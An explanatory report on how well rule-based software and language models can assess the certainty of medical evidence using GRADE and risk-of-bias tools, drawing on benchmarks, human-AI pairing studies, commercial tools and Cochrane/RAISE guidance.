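Software can apply GRADE's rules consistently if people first make the judgements that the rules depend on. Language models have done much worse when they had to make those judgements themselves. When researchers gave 25 models the studies behind Cochrane reviews, the best model reached the reviewers' conclusion on 62.4% of questions. All the models did worst on questions where the reviewers had called an effect uncertain. Those models date from 2025 or earlier.

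### From high to low certainty

In an invented example, reviewers ask whether a new tablet relieves chronic back pain in people over 65. They find four randomised trials that compared it with a placebo (a dummy tablet) and measured pain after 12 weeks on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Trial | Participants | Pain relief beyond placebo (points) | Risk of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 1.6 | High (missing data) |
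| B | 100 | 1.2 | Low |
| C | 100 | 1.0 | Low |
| D | 100 | 1.1 | Low |

A meta-analysis gives more weight to trials with more precise results. If pain scores vary equally in all four trials, the weights are proportional to the number of participants, and the pooled benefit is (200 × 1.6 + 100 × 1.2 + 100 × 1.0 + 100 × 1.1) ÷ 500 = 1.3 points. With a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 2.5 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 1.74. Software can do all of these calculations. The evidence starts at high certainty because it comes from randomised trials, and the reviewers then go through GRADE's five reasons for lowering that rating.

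| Reason to rate down | What software can calculate | What the reviewers decide | Certainty afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Trial A has 40% of the weight; without it the benefit is 1.1 points | Trial A does not dominate the result | High |
| Inconsistency | The results differ no more than chance would produce | There is nothing to explain | High |
| Indirectness | Nothing | Results from people under 60 may not apply to people over 65 | Moderate |
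| Imprecision | The interval runs from 0.86 to 1.74 | A benefit of less than 1 point would not matter to patients | Low |
| Publication bias | Four trials are too few for the usual statistical tests | Trial registers show no sign of unpublished results | Low |

Other reviewers could reasonably disagree with three of these decisions. Some would rate the evidence down for risk of bias because they consider 40% too much weight for a flawed trial.

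Judging indirectness takes knowledge from outside the trials, because no statistic shows how different the participants can be from the people being treated before the difference matters. These trials all excluded people over 60. One reviewer may doubt that the result applies to older people, knowing that they clear the drug more slowly or that their back pain often has different causes. Another may see no reason why the painkiller would stop working in older people.

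For imprecision, these reviewers took 1 point as the smallest benefit that matters to patients, and the interval includes smaller benefits. If they had asked only whether the tablet works better than placebo, they would have compared the interval with zero and not lowered the rating. The comparison is simple arithmetic once someone has chosen the threshold, but choosing it can confuse people too. *GRADE Certainty Ratings*, a guidance paper on this point, acknowledges that an earlier way of classifying thresholds confused some GRADE users.

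Inconsistency was easy to rate only because the trials agreed. If trial A had found a benefit of 4 points, the reviewers would have had to judge whether something about the trial, such as a higher dose, explained the difference.

Each of the three disputed decisions has two defensible answers, which gives eight possible combinations. One leads to high certainty, three to moderate, three to low and one to very low. A model could therefore get every number right and still give a different rating from the reviewers, without either being clearly wrong.

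### Automating GRADE with rules

Reviewers with several years of experience need a median of 30 minutes to rate the evidence for one outcome, according to *Automating Quality Assessment of Medical Evidence in Systematic Reviews*. The 2023 paper also describes an early attempt to automate the task with EvidenceGRADEr, a machine-learning system trained on 13,440 bodies of evidence from 2,252 Cochrane reviews.

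EvidenceGRADEr was fairly good at predicting when reviewers had rated evidence down for risk of bias (F1 of 0.78) or imprecision (0.75). Its F1 was only 0.3 to 0.4 for inconsistency, indirectness and publication bias, largely because reviewers cite these reasons much less often, which left the system fewer examples to learn from. It scored 0.5 on the four-level grade and 0.74 when the researchers merged the grades into two. Its inputs included the abstract and conclusions, which reviewers write only after interpreting the evidence.

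A newer program, URSE, uses an algorithm designed to make GRADE more objective. *Toward automating GRADE classification* (2025) compares URSE's ratings with those of human evaluators for 115 Cochrane reviews. The ratings matched 63.2% of the time, with a κ of 0.44.

| What URSE rated | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Imprecision, from the number of participants | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Risk of bias | 0.73 | 0.70 |
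| Inconsistency, from I² | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Quality of the review's own methods | 0.98 | 0.99 |

I² is the share of the variation between trials' results that chance does not explain. Both I² and the number of participants are easy to calculate, which helps to explain the high accuracy, but neither captures the whole GRADE decision. The four back pain trials have 500 participants, but whether their result is precise enough depends on the smallest benefit the reviewers care about. The interval includes benefits below 1 point but none below 0.5. The quality of the review's methods is not one of GRADE's five reasons for downgrading evidence.

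Errors in each part also add up. If URSE's errors in the four parts were independent, it would get all four right in 0.97 × 0.73 × 0.90 × 0.98 = 62% of cases, close to its actual agreement on the final rating. Most of the disagreement comes from risk of bias. URSE's developers advise against full automation because GRADE depends on subjective judgement and on understanding how researchers produced the evidence.

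Rules did far better when people supplied the difficult ratings. *A semi-automated approach facilitated the assessment of the certainty of evidence* (Kamso, Whittle and colleagues, 2026) applied rules for study limitations, indirectness and inconsistency to two living network meta-analyses, which researchers update as new trials appear. Two reviewers first rated the indirectness of every study by hand. The rules then combined those ratings with risk-of-bias ratings and measures of how much the results varied.

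The team checked 374 comparisons between pairs of treatments. The automated ratings matched the reviewers' consensus on all 292 comparisons (78%) that rested on a single study, and the overall ratings matched on 96% of the other 82. The agreement is impressive, but inconsistency between studies could not arise in the single-study comparisons. The reviewers also saw each suggested rating before they confirmed or changed it, which probably made them more likely to agree. The result shows that rules can combine judgements much as experts do, but not that software can make those judgements.

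Other tools are at a similar stage. *Automated tools for evidence quality assessment* (2026), a scoping review (a survey of existing research on a topic), found 20 studies of 12 tools in a search up to February 2025. Half of the tools were still experimental and needed human oversight, and 58% were designed for randomised trials. The search ended too early to include most of the recent work with language models.

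### GRADErater and the choices left to people

The GRADE Working Group is developing an official tool called GRADErater. *AI-enabled GRADE* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) explains that the developers began with decision rules for each reason to change a rating, in both ordinary and network meta-analyses. They took the rules from official GRADE guidance and had GRADE experts validate them. The tool must be transparent and understandable, and people must oversee its ratings.

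Features that use generative AI will come later. A first version of the tool is online, but when Sousa-Pinto and colleagues published their paper, they were still evaluating the tool's rules and interface and had not yet sought the Working Group's formal approval. They also plan to connect it to GRADEpro, the software that many reviewers use to prepare GRADE tables. A notice for Cochrane's *GRADE Workshop* lists related projects, including language models that help guideline groups choose and rank questions and outcomes.

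Starting with rules makes errors easier to trace. If GRADErater rated the back pain evidence down for imprecision, a reviewer could find the threshold it had used and change it. A language model that graded the evidence directly might give a plausible explanation that did not reflect how it had reached the grade. But with rules, someone still has to supply the threshold and decide whether people under 60 are similar enough to people over 65.

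Gordon Guyatt of McMaster University, who helped to create GRADE, makes a similar point. His group is building its own AI instrument for reviews that compare two treatments, and Guyatt (2026), in *GRADE Meets AI*, reports that it needs intensive collaboration between software and people. A reviewer must specify or check, among other things:

- the exact question, and the source for estimates of patients' risk without treatment;
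- the threshold for rating certainty and, if it is the smallest effect that matters to patients, its value for every outcome;
- how much weight high-risk studies can carry before they dominate the evidence;
- the statistical model for pooling the results;
- which groups of patients to analyse separately, and which group should benefit more.

Guyatt thinks language models can speed up technical tasks but cannot yet replace the deliberation that GRADE requires. He wants software to justify each important decision so that a person who understands GRADE can check it. He considers moving from evidence to a recommendation even harder for models, and still well beyond the most advanced ones, because a guideline panel must also weigh patients' values, costs, feasibility and equity.

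His essay draws on experience with the instrument and gives no test results. It also combines two reasons for keeping people involved. The first is that a model may be unable to judge whether high-risk studies dominate the evidence, though a better model could. The second is that someone has to decide whose preferences to use when choosing the smallest pain reduction worth having, however capable the model is. A model could find published estimates, but patients who fear side effects may want a larger benefit than patients in severe pain.

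### Asking language models for a grade

In two tests, researchers asked language models to state the strength of evidence directly. The models performed poorly in both, but the researchers had not shown them the underlying studies.

Wang and Chen (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, tested GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5, which they identified as the leading small and large general models as of August 2025. They wrote questions from the abstracts of 8,533 Cochrane reviews, then gave the models the questions without the abstracts. Choosing from five labels for quality of evidence, GPT-5 matched the reference label 38.8% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 32.1%. GPT-5 answered the clinical questions correctly 67.8% of the time.

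GPT-5 did especially poorly when the reference answer was that there was not enough evidence. It identified 37% of those cases, and only 30% of its "no evidence" answers were right. Its accuracy on the clinical questions rose from 59.1% for the least-cited reviews to 79.1% for the most-cited, which suggests that it was partly recalling well-known findings.

Another result suggests that models may rank evidence correctly but rate weak evidence too highly. GPT-4o-mini scored the quality of evidence behind American Heart Association recommendations on a scale of 1 to 5. Recommendations based on several randomised trials or meta-analyses averaged about 4.1 to 4.2, while those based on limited data or expert opinion still averaged about 3.6 to 3.8.

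GPT-4o generated the reference labels for the Cochrane questions from the abstracts. When Wang and Chen checked 100 of the questions and answers, 86% were fully consistent with the abstracts and another 6% were partly correct. Some of the tested models' apparent errors may therefore be errors in the labels. A more basic limitation is that the models were not shown the evidence, so the test mostly measured what they remembered or could guess.

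*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) reports even worse results for 22 models that anyone can download. They ranged from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and included Llama 3.3 70B and several medical and reasoning models. Each model read a short clinical claim and had to rate the evidence behind it as high, moderate, low or very low. The median accuracy was 22.2%, or 21.8% with eight worked examples in the prompt. These medians exclude six models that gave no usable ratings without examples. Random guessing among the four grades would score 25%.

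A separate statistical program that read the models' internal states did better, with a median accuracy of about 47%. Tayebi Arasteh concludes that the models contain information about the strength of evidence that they do not express. The program's scores tended to rise with the reference grade, but always answering "low" would have been slightly more accurate, at 48.5%, because 1,501 of the 3,093 test claims had that grade. The signal it detected also came largely from the wording of the claims and did not carry over from one grading system to another.

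The way the claims were graded makes this a poor test of GRADE. About 96% of the graded claims came from single trials, which Tayebi Arasteh ranked by an automated risk-of-bias score and divided into three bands. A model could not know where a trial fell in that ranking. Most of the claims graded "high" were about medical practices that later trials had overturned, and they kept the grade from before the reversal, so a model that knew the newer evidence and answered "very low" would have been marked wrong.

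### Giving models the studies

*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2026) sets a more realistic task. Its benchmark, MedEvidence, has 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews published between 2014 and 2024. For each question, a model receives the studies that the reviewers used and must reach a conclusion from them without seeing the review.

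Three people with postgraduate training wrote the questions by hand from the reviews' main results. Each question asks how an outcome with one treatment compares with the same outcome with another, and the model can answer "higher", "lower", "no difference", "insufficient data" or "uncertain effect". "Insufficient data" means that no study provided enough data for an analysis. "Uncertain effect" means that the reviewers analysed the data but could not reach a definite conclusion. The question writers checked that studies with usable numbers carried at least 75% of the weight in the reviewers' analysis, and recorded the reviewers' GRADE rating where there was one.

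DeepSeek V3 did best, with 62.4% of answers correct (95% confidence interval 56.4% to 68.5%), followed by GPT-4.1 with 60.4%. DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell to 32.4% without the studies, so the models were not simply recalling the reviews.

For comparison, Polzak and colleagues gave 20 questions each to three clinicians, who saw the same material as the models and spent about ten minutes on each question. They scored between 65% and 75% and averaged 71.7% (43 of 60 correct). With so few answers, the plausible range for clinicians is about 60% to 83%, which overlaps with DeepSeek V3's. The models may well be worse than clinicians at this task, but the sample is too small to show by how much. The clinicians agreed moderately with each other (κ = 0.43).

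### Where the models went wrong

Accuracy rose steadily with the certainty of the evidence. It also depended on whether the individual studies supported the review's conclusion. DeepSeek V3 was right 92.5% of the time when every study did, but only 41.2% when none did.

That drop partly reflects how the researchers measured agreement. They had DeepSeek V3 answer each question from one study at a time, and counted a study as agreeing if the model's answer matched the review's. If the model misread a study, the study counted as disagreeing, and the model was also likely to get the whole question wrong. When a question has only one study, answering from that study and answering the whole question are almost the same task. Two clinicians each repeated the check on 50 questions and agreed with DeepSeek V3's classification 74% of the time, so the classification was not arbitrary. But the true effect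 of conflicting studies is probably smaller than the fall from 92% to 41%.

All the models did worst on questions whose correct answer was "uncertain effect". They rarely chose it and often answered "no difference" instead. "No difference" means that a treatment probably has no important effect, for example because a trial shows that it changes the death rate by at most a tiny amount in either direction. The effect is uncertain when the data are compatible with both a large benefit and a large harm, so nobody knows whether there is an important difference.

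One question of this kind was whether daily testing of pupils' contacts in schools led to more coronavirus infections than ten days of isolation. Cochrane's reviewers were uncertain because many staff test results were missing and the confidence interval was wide. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference" and mentioned neither problem. It also relied on figures for infections with symptoms, although the question was about all infections. None of the 24 models in this comparison answered the question correctly.

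In another case, a model had to compare the risk of a dangerous inflammatory reaction with early and delayed HIV treatment. One study found a significantly higher risk with early treatment, and the other found no significant difference. The model answered "higher". The reviewers were uncertain because there were few cases, and because the diagnosis can be very subjective and the people who made it knew which treatment each patient had received.

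Models also accepted conclusions that did not follow from the researchers' data. A trial of methylphenidate in Parkinson's disease reported that fatigue fell significantly in the drug group but not in the placebo group. DeepSeek V3 concluded that the drug reduced fatigue. But a significant change in one group and a non-significant change in the other do not show that the groups differ. Cochrane's reviewers compared the groups directly and found no difference, which all 24 models missed.

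Other errors were mainly arithmetic. Three trials compared two ways for untrained bystanders to perform resuscitation, and none found a significant difference in survival, so a model answered "no difference". But when the reviewers pooled the trials, survival was 21% higher with continuous chest compressions (95% confidence interval 1% to 46%). The model had been told to give a rationale and an answer, but not to run a meta-analysis. Statistical software could prevent this kind of error, but it would not have stopped a model from overlooking that the people diagnosing a reaction were unblinded.

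Polzak and colleagues conclude that the models lack scientific scepticism. The individual cases support this, but the models' poorer performance on weaker evidence is harder to interpret. Nearly all questions with the answer "uncertain effect" rest on weak evidence, so this trend partly reflects the models' tendency to avoid that answer.

The scoring could also penalise a sceptical model. If a review stated that a treatment "may reduce" an outcome, the benchmark's answer was "lower", even though in GRADE that wording usually signals low certainty. If reviewers wrote that the tablet in the four back pain trials may reduce pain, a model that answered "uncertain effect" would be marked wrong. The benchmark also treats "no significant difference" as "no difference", although a non-significant result may not rule out a large effect. These labels may explain some of the models' confusion between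 "no difference" and "uncertain effect".

### Telling models to grade the evidence

The researchers then used a longer prompt to try to make the models more critical. They told each model to act as a Cochrane review author, summarise every study, state its design and population, and assign a level of evidence from a table. The model then answered the question from its summaries.

With this prompt, accuracy still depended on the certainty of the evidence, and DeepSeek V3's overall score fell by nearly 20 percentage points. The prompt helped the five models that had scored worst with the basic prompt, but several of the best models did worse.

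However, the table in the prompt ranked studies mainly by type, with systematic reviews of randomised trials at the top and expert opinion at the bottom, rather than following GRADE. Cochrane reviews of treatments rely mostly on randomised trials, so such a ranking does little to separate sound trials from flawed ones. The models also worked from summaries, which may have left out details they needed. They might do better with a prompt that took them through GRADE's five reasons one by one, with a threshold for each outcome.

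Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised Llama 4 Maverick's score from 44.8% to 63.2%, slightly above DeepSeek V3's best score, but lowered DeepSeek V3's score to 57.5%. Much of Llama's gain may have come from learning the answer format, because fewer than 60% of its answers without examples were in a valid format and the researchers counted every invalid answer as wrong. In one case, DeepSeek V3 reached the right conclusion but was marked wrong because it had put its answer in bold.

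### Size, reasoning and medical training

Larger models did better up to about 70 billion parameters, with little gain beyond that. Training for step-by-step reasoning did not consistently help, and extra training on medical texts usually lowered the score. The results below, for questions with different kinds of source material, help explain why.

| Model | Type | Abstracts only | Full texts only | Both |
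|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | General | 37.7% | 33.3% | 24.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | General | 60.0% | 38.1% | 61.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | General | 59.2% | 34.9% | 42.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | General | 55.4% | 36.5% | 49.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, trained on DeepSeek R1's output | Reasoning | 63.8% | 42.9% | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | General | 63.8% | 46.0% | 77.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Reasoning | 60.0% | 52.4% | 63.2% |
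| HuatuoGPT-o1 70B | Medical reasoning | 60.0% | 3.2% | 3.5% |

HuatuoGPT-o1 70B matched Llama 3.1 70B on questions that came with only abstracts, but failed almost completely when it received full papers. It could accept much less text at once than most of the other models, and it often gave answers in an invalid format. We therefore can't infer much from its low overall score about whether medical training makes a model worse at weighing evidence.

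The evidence on reasoning is also mixed, and reasoning training did not reliably help the models of that period. DeepSeek V3 beat the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 overall, but R1 did better on full texts. The Llama model with reasoning training beat the ordinary version on all three kinds of question. Polzak and colleagues list OpenAI's o1 as a non-reasoning model, although OpenAI built it to reason step by step.

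For most models, accuracy generally fell as the amount of text grew. The average across all the models was 50.4% on abstract-only questions and 29.8% on full-text questions, but the two groups contain different questions. When the researchers replaced the full papers with abstracts for the same questions, most of the weakest models improved, while the strongest usually did worse. DeepSeek R1 scored 4.8 percentage points higher with full texts. Better models could evidently use the extra information, which an AI literature tool that reads only abstracts doesn't have.

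### Limits of the benchmark

The models often had less information than the reviewers. Only 114 of the 329 source articles were available in full, so for the other 215 the models had just the abstract. Abstracts seldom explain how researchers concealed the allocation or dealt with missing data, so a reviewer who had read the full paper might call an effect uncertain for reasons missing from the abstract. The clinicians faced the same restriction, so their scores are a fairer comparison for the models than the reviewers' conclusions.

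Each answer comes from a single review, and another team might have reached a different conclusion from the same studies. The sample favours simpler reviews because the researchers excluded any that had more than 12 studies or included a study whose abstract they could not obtain. The number of questions they scored is also unclear, because all the overall scores in their main comparisons are multiples of 0.4 percentage points, which fits 250 questions but not 284.

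Nearly all the models tested date from 2024 and the first half of 2025. The newest, OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B, came out in August 2025. A limited search in October 2026 found no retest of MedEvidence with newer models. Newer models would probably score higher, just as ChatGPT-5 scored higher than ChatGPT-4o in Nagao and Kawakita's risk-of-bias test. It is less clear whether they would also express uncertainty more readily. In Wang and Chen's test, GPT-5 was still poor at identifying a lack of evidence, although it was given no studies to work from.

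## What do the tools in use offer, and how far can a reviewer rely on them?

Most AI literature tools show indirect signs of quality, such as the type of study, the journal or the number of citations, or give reviewers a form to fill in, rather than rating how well a study was run. A few use a model to rate studies. The best evidence so far supports using a model's ratings to check those a person has already made. In a test from 2023 and 2024, this kind of check caught about three-quarters of one reviewer's mistakes on a reporting checklist, but saved little work on an assessment tool that required more judgement.

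### What the tools show about study quality

Consensus, a search engine for research papers, labels randomised trials, highly cited papers and papers from "rigorous" journals in its results, according to SMU Libraries at Singapore Management University. The University of Virginia Library says a "Rigorous Journal" is one in the top half of an index compiled by the company SciScore. SciScore (2022) describes the index as a ranking of thousands of journals on criteria such as blinding and randomisation. Consensus warns that highly cited papers are not necessarily more valid. It also uses a language model to extract each study's population, methods, sample size and results.

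The journal label is about a journal's papers in general. If the massage trial had appeared in a top-half journal, it would carry the label even though its pain result is at high risk of bias. The label for randomised trials is more useful because GRADE starts such trials at high certainty, but this label does not separate a sound trial from a flawed one.

OpenEvidence, which answers doctors' questions from the medical literature, also labels its sources. OpenEvidence's *Why Was This Source Cited?* lists three labels, for sources that are highly relevant, come from top journals or are new. None describes a study's methods. Scite sorts citations by whether the later paper supports, disputes or only mentions the earlier one. This gives some idea of whether a finding has held up, but several trials with the same flaw can support each other's findings.

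Elicit's workflow for systematic reviews covers search, screening, data extraction and a final report, but Elicit describes no separate step for appraisal. Elicit's *Start a systematic review* explains that users can add their own columns to the extraction table and try them first on ten randomly chosen papers. A reviewer could add a column for the number of participants who dropped out, or one for whether the risk of bias is high. The reviewer can check the number of dropouts against the paper, but the risk-of-bias column leaves the judgement to the model, with a prompt that probably nobody has tested. Cochrane quotes this point from the guidance on responsible AI use: "Writing prompts for a language model is building an AI tool."

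Review-management platforms, which help teams organise a systematic review, mostly leave the judgement to people. Covidence offers Cochrane's risk-of-bias form and lets teams design their own, according to the University of New Mexico's *Covidence* guide. It also warns reviewers if a study has been retracted, has an expression of concern or comes from a problematic journal, and updates these alerts every 12 hours. Rayyan's *Assess Risk of Bias with Methodological Rigor* describes a workspace where reviewers answer the signalling questions in RoB 2, ROBINS-I, QUADAS-2 and other tools, and attach evidence from the paper. The description does not mention ratings by a model.

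Nested Knowledge's Smart Critical Appraisal feature uses a language model to fill in an existing appraisal tool, and reviewers then check the answers. Nested Knowledge's *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis* calls the feature validated and traceable. Its headline figures, a time saving of about 85% and recall of at least 90%, come from an evaluation of Nested Knowledge's whole workflow, and neither measures whether a risk-of-bias rating is correct.

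General "deep research" agents, such as those built into ChatGPT and Gemini, search the web, read what they find and write a report with citations. They have no fixed step for appraising studies. A user can ask one to apply RoB 2, but the result depends on the prompt and on whether the agent obtained the full paper and the protocol.

| Tool | What it shows about quality | Who judges the methods |
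|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Study type, citations, journal ranking | User |
| OpenEvidence | Relevance, journal, newness | User |
| Scite | Whether later papers support or dispute the finding | User |
| Elicit | Answers to the questions in each column | User, or the model if the user asks it to |
| Covidence | Integrity alerts, appraisal forms | Reviewers |
| Rayyan | Appraisal forms | Reviewers |
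| Nested Knowledge | A form completed by a model | Model, then reviewers |
| Deep research agents | Whatever the prompt requests | Model |

In all the risk-of-bias tests described earlier, researchers gave the papers and a prompt directly to a model instead of using one of these commercial products. A product may use a different model, its own prompts and only selected passages, so its ratings could be better or worse than those tests suggest. The makers' evaluations mostly cover other tasks. *Evaluating AI-assisted systematic literature review*, by researchers at Pfizer and Elicit, compares a tool with Cochrane reviews on search, screening and extraction, but not on appraisal.

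### Models alone and people alone

Woelfle, Hirt and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Human-AI Collaboration for Common Evidence Appraisal Tools*, asked whether a person and a model together do better than either alone. They used existing ratings of 112 systematic reviews in children's surgery and 56 randomised trials. For each set they had two people's separate ratings and the consensus that the two had reached. Between July 2023 and April 2024, five models rated the same papers with three tools:

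- PRISMA, in its older version with 27 items, covers what a systematic review reports;
- AMSTAR has 11 items on how well reviewers conducted a systematic review;
- PRECIS-2 has nine domains on how closely a trial resembles ordinary care, as opposed to treatment under ideal conditions.

The prompt told each model to quote relevant passages for every item, explain its reasoning and then give a rating. The table shows how often each rater matched the consensus.

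| Rater | PRISMA | AMSTAR | PRECIS-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First human rater | 89% | 89% | 75% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70% | 74% | 45% |
| Claude 2 | 70% | 63% | 44% |
| GPT-4 | 69% | 70% | 38% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 53% | 55% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 64% | 59% | 48% |

Every model did worse than the people on every tool. Part of the gap arises because the two people set the consensus themselves, so any mistake they shared counted as correct. But this is unlikely to fully explain differences of 15 to 37 percentage points.

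On PRECIS-2, the models did little better than chance, with κ between 0.01 and 0.12. GPT-3.5 scored highest, although it was one of the weakest models elsewhere. Woelfle and colleagues suspect this was because it tended to rate trials as pragmatic (close to ordinary care), which most of them were. People also found PRECIS-2 hard to apply, and the two human raters agreed on only 57% of its ratings.

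Woelfle and colleagues then combined nine ratings of each item, two from every model except GPT-4, which supplied only one because it was expensive. When all nine ratings of a PRISMA item agreed, they were right 88% of the time, about as often as a person. But they agreed on only 26% of the items, leaving the other 74% for a person to rate. For AMSTAR, unanimous ratings were right 89% of the time, but 84% of the items were left for people to rate.

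### Pairing a person with a model

The last approach that Woelfle and colleagues tested uses a model as the second reader. One person and the model rate every item separately. If their ratings match, the team accepts the rating. If they differ, the team defers the item to a second person, who also rates it.

The accepted ratings were more accurate than those of a person alone. On PRISMA, accuracy ranged from 89% with GPT-4 (25% of items deferred) to 96% with Claude 2 (35% deferred). On AMSTAR, it ranged from 91% with GPT-4 (27% deferred) to 95% with Claude 3 Opus (30% deferred), except with GPT-3.5, where it reached 96% but 52% of items were deferred.

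These percentages exclude the deferred items, so they do not measure the accuracy of the whole process. Readers can use the published counts for the first human rater and Claude 2 on PRISMA to work out what happened to all 3,024 ratings.

| Result | Ratings | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| Same rating, and it matches the consensus | 1,883 | Accepts it correctly |
| Same rating, but it differs from the consensus | 87 | Accepts it wrongly |
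| Only the person is right | 803 | Asks a second person |
| Only Claude 2 is right | 233 | Asks a second person |
| Both are wrong, with different ratings | 18 | Asks a second person |

The person made 338 mistakes (87 + 233 + 18). Deferral would send 251 of them (74%) to a second person, who would rate only 35% of the items. A random 35% of the items would have contained about 35% of the mistakes, so Claude 2's disagreements were a good guide to the person's mistakes, even though Claude 2 was itself wrong on 30% of items. About one in 23 of the accepted ratings would still be wrong.

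GPT-4 was much less useful as a second reader, although it matched the consensus almost as often as Claude 2 did. When GPT-4 and the person gave the same PRISMA rating, that rating was right 89% of the time, the same as the person's accuracy alone, because GPT-4 had made most of the same mistakes. A second reader is valuable if its mistakes differ from the first reader's, so a team cannot choose a model for this job by its overall accuracy.

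Pairing a person with a model hardly helped for PRECIS-2. With Claude 3 Opus, a second person would have to rate 75% of the items to see 83% of the first person's mistakes, only slightly better than picking items at random. RoB 2 also requires inference when it asks whether missing data or knowledge of the treatment probably affected a result. Woelfle and colleagues did not test RoB 2, but their results give little reason to expect that pairing with a model of that period would have saved much work on those questions.

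A better model should reduce the number of deferred items. Suppose a person is right on 89% of yes-or-no items, a newer model is right on 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They would disagree on about 19% of items, and only one in 74 accepted ratings would be wrong. Woelfle and colleagues have published their data and code, so other researchers could repeat the test with current models.

### What deferral costs

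The models were cheap to run, from about $1 per 100 papers with Mixtral to $115 with GPT-4, and took between ten seconds and two minutes per paper. Reviewers' time matters more, and the models can reduce only the second reviewer's work because the first still rates everything.

Woelfle and colleagues warn that even this saving may be small, because the second person may need to read the whole paper before answering any of the deferred items. If each person needs 20 minutes to read a paper and ten to answer the PRISMA items, two people spend an hour on it. Sparing the second person 65% of the answers saves six and a half minutes, or 11% of that hour. With 27 items per paper and a third of them deferred, nearly every paper would need a second reader.

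Makers advertise much larger savings. Elicit says that its workflow can save up to 80% of the time a systematic review usually takes "without sacrificing accuracy". That figure covers searching, screening and extraction, which can involve thousands of abstracts, and it can't be applied to appraisal. A reviewer who properly checks a model's RoB 2 rating has to read the trial, which is much of the work of rating it. So even if the model takes only two minutes, its use saves only part of the half-hour or more that a trained reviewer would need to rate the trial without it.

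### Accepting a model's wrong rating

The people in Woelfle and colleagues' data rated studies without seeing the models' answers, so the models could not influence them. But in many tools, a reviewer sees the model's suggestion first and then accepts or changes it. People may accept a mistake they would not have made themselves, a tendency known as automation bias.

Even a mild tendency to adopt the model's answer would undermine deferral. On 803 PRISMA items, the person was right and Claude 2 was wrong. If the person had seen Claude 2's answer and switched to it on one in ten of those items, wrong ratings that nobody rechecked would have risen from 87 to 167. If the person had also accepted one in ten of Claude 2's corrections, the share of deferred items would have fallen from 35% to 31%. The team would see fewer disagreements and have less work, and might conclude that the process had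 improved.

There is little direct evidence of how often reviewers defer to a tool's suggestions when appraising studies. Reviewers accepted most suggestions from INSPECT-AI and from Kamso and colleagues' GRADE rules, but they saw each one before deciding, so they may have accepted them because the suggestions were good, because they deferred to them, or both. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could randomly assign reviewers to see a correct suggestion, a deliberately wrong one or none, and compare how often they reach the right rating.

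In the review of vagus nerve stimulation, four models rated the trials before any person did, which is the order most exposed to this problem. It is safer for a person to record a rating before seeing the model's, and ordinary software can enforce that order. Rayyan, for example, already keeps reviewers' assessments separate until the reviewers are ready to settle disagreements.

### What Cochrane and RAISE allow

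Flemyng and colleagues (2025) set out a joint position on AI for Cochrane and three other organisations that produce research reviews. Review authors may use AI if they can show that it will not compromise the rigour or integrity of their review. They remain responsible for the result, and people must oversee the process. Review authors must declare any use of AI that makes or suggests a judgement, including risk-of-bias and GRADE ratings, but they generally don't need to declare help with spelling or grammar. They should give the tool's name and version, the date of use, their reasons for trusting it, its limitations and any financial interest they have in it.

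The practical advice comes from RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis), a set of three guidance papers by more than 30 people from several organisations. The 2026 version, as Cochrane summarises it, sorts uses of AI into five categories:

- acceptable for use;
- acceptable if a person checks the output;
- acceptable if reviewers validate the tool within their own review;
- suitable only for exploring ideas or supplementing established methods;
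- not acceptable.

Thomas and Hair, in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, place quality assessment in the third category, along with screening and data extraction. Nested Knowledge, which has no connection with RAISE, interprets the guidance more strictly for appraisal. It says that a model should only supplement human appraisal because the risk of invented content is high, and that tools for applying GRADE are still in development. It adds that automation is difficult partly because agreement between human raters is low, which makes reliable reference ratings hard to collect.

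RAISE describes search agents such as Undermind, Elicit and Asta Find Papers as acceptable for getting a first sense of the literature, but advises against using them for the formal search in a review.

According to Flemyng's *Right tool, right job*, the current recommendation for all tools that use language models is "proceed with mitigations". Reviewers must either check the output themselves or validate the tool by running a small study within their review. She also lists reasons to reject a tool altogether, such as a lack of published validation in a relevant context or performance claims that rest only on the developer's own studies.

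Most reviews include too few trials to measure precisely how often a model agrees with human raters. Suppose a team is reviewing 40 trials. Two people rate ten of them without seeing the model's ratings, and the model matches their consensus on nine. The 95% confidence interval for its true agreement runs from about 55% to nearly 100%, which is too wide to justify relying on it for the other 30. If the team had rated 60 trials and found 54 matches, the interval would still run from about 80% to 96%, and most reviews don't have 60 trials to use for validation. For a small review, checking every rating is more realistic, but it saves less time.

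Flemyng acknowledges that there is no agreement on what makes a tool "good enough". Cochrane has therefore set its own limits for CESAR, a study that compares people working in the usual way with semi-automated and fully automated methods in updates of roughly 15 Cochrane reviews. For data extraction, Cochrane will stop using a tool if its measured sensitivity is below 92%, or if the upper end of the confidence interval is below 97%. A tool with a sensitivity of 94% and an interval from 91% to 96% would pass the first test but fail the second. Cochrane will also drop a tool if more than 3% of its extractions contain a major error, meaning an error that could lead to a wrong conclusion.

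CESAR sets no limits for appraisal because it does not test appraisal. Cochrane chose screening and data extraction because earlier research had found language models most promising for those tasks. Gartlehner explains in *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods* that the researchers will trace how extraction errors affect meta-analyses and certainty ratings, but will not ask a model to make those ratings.

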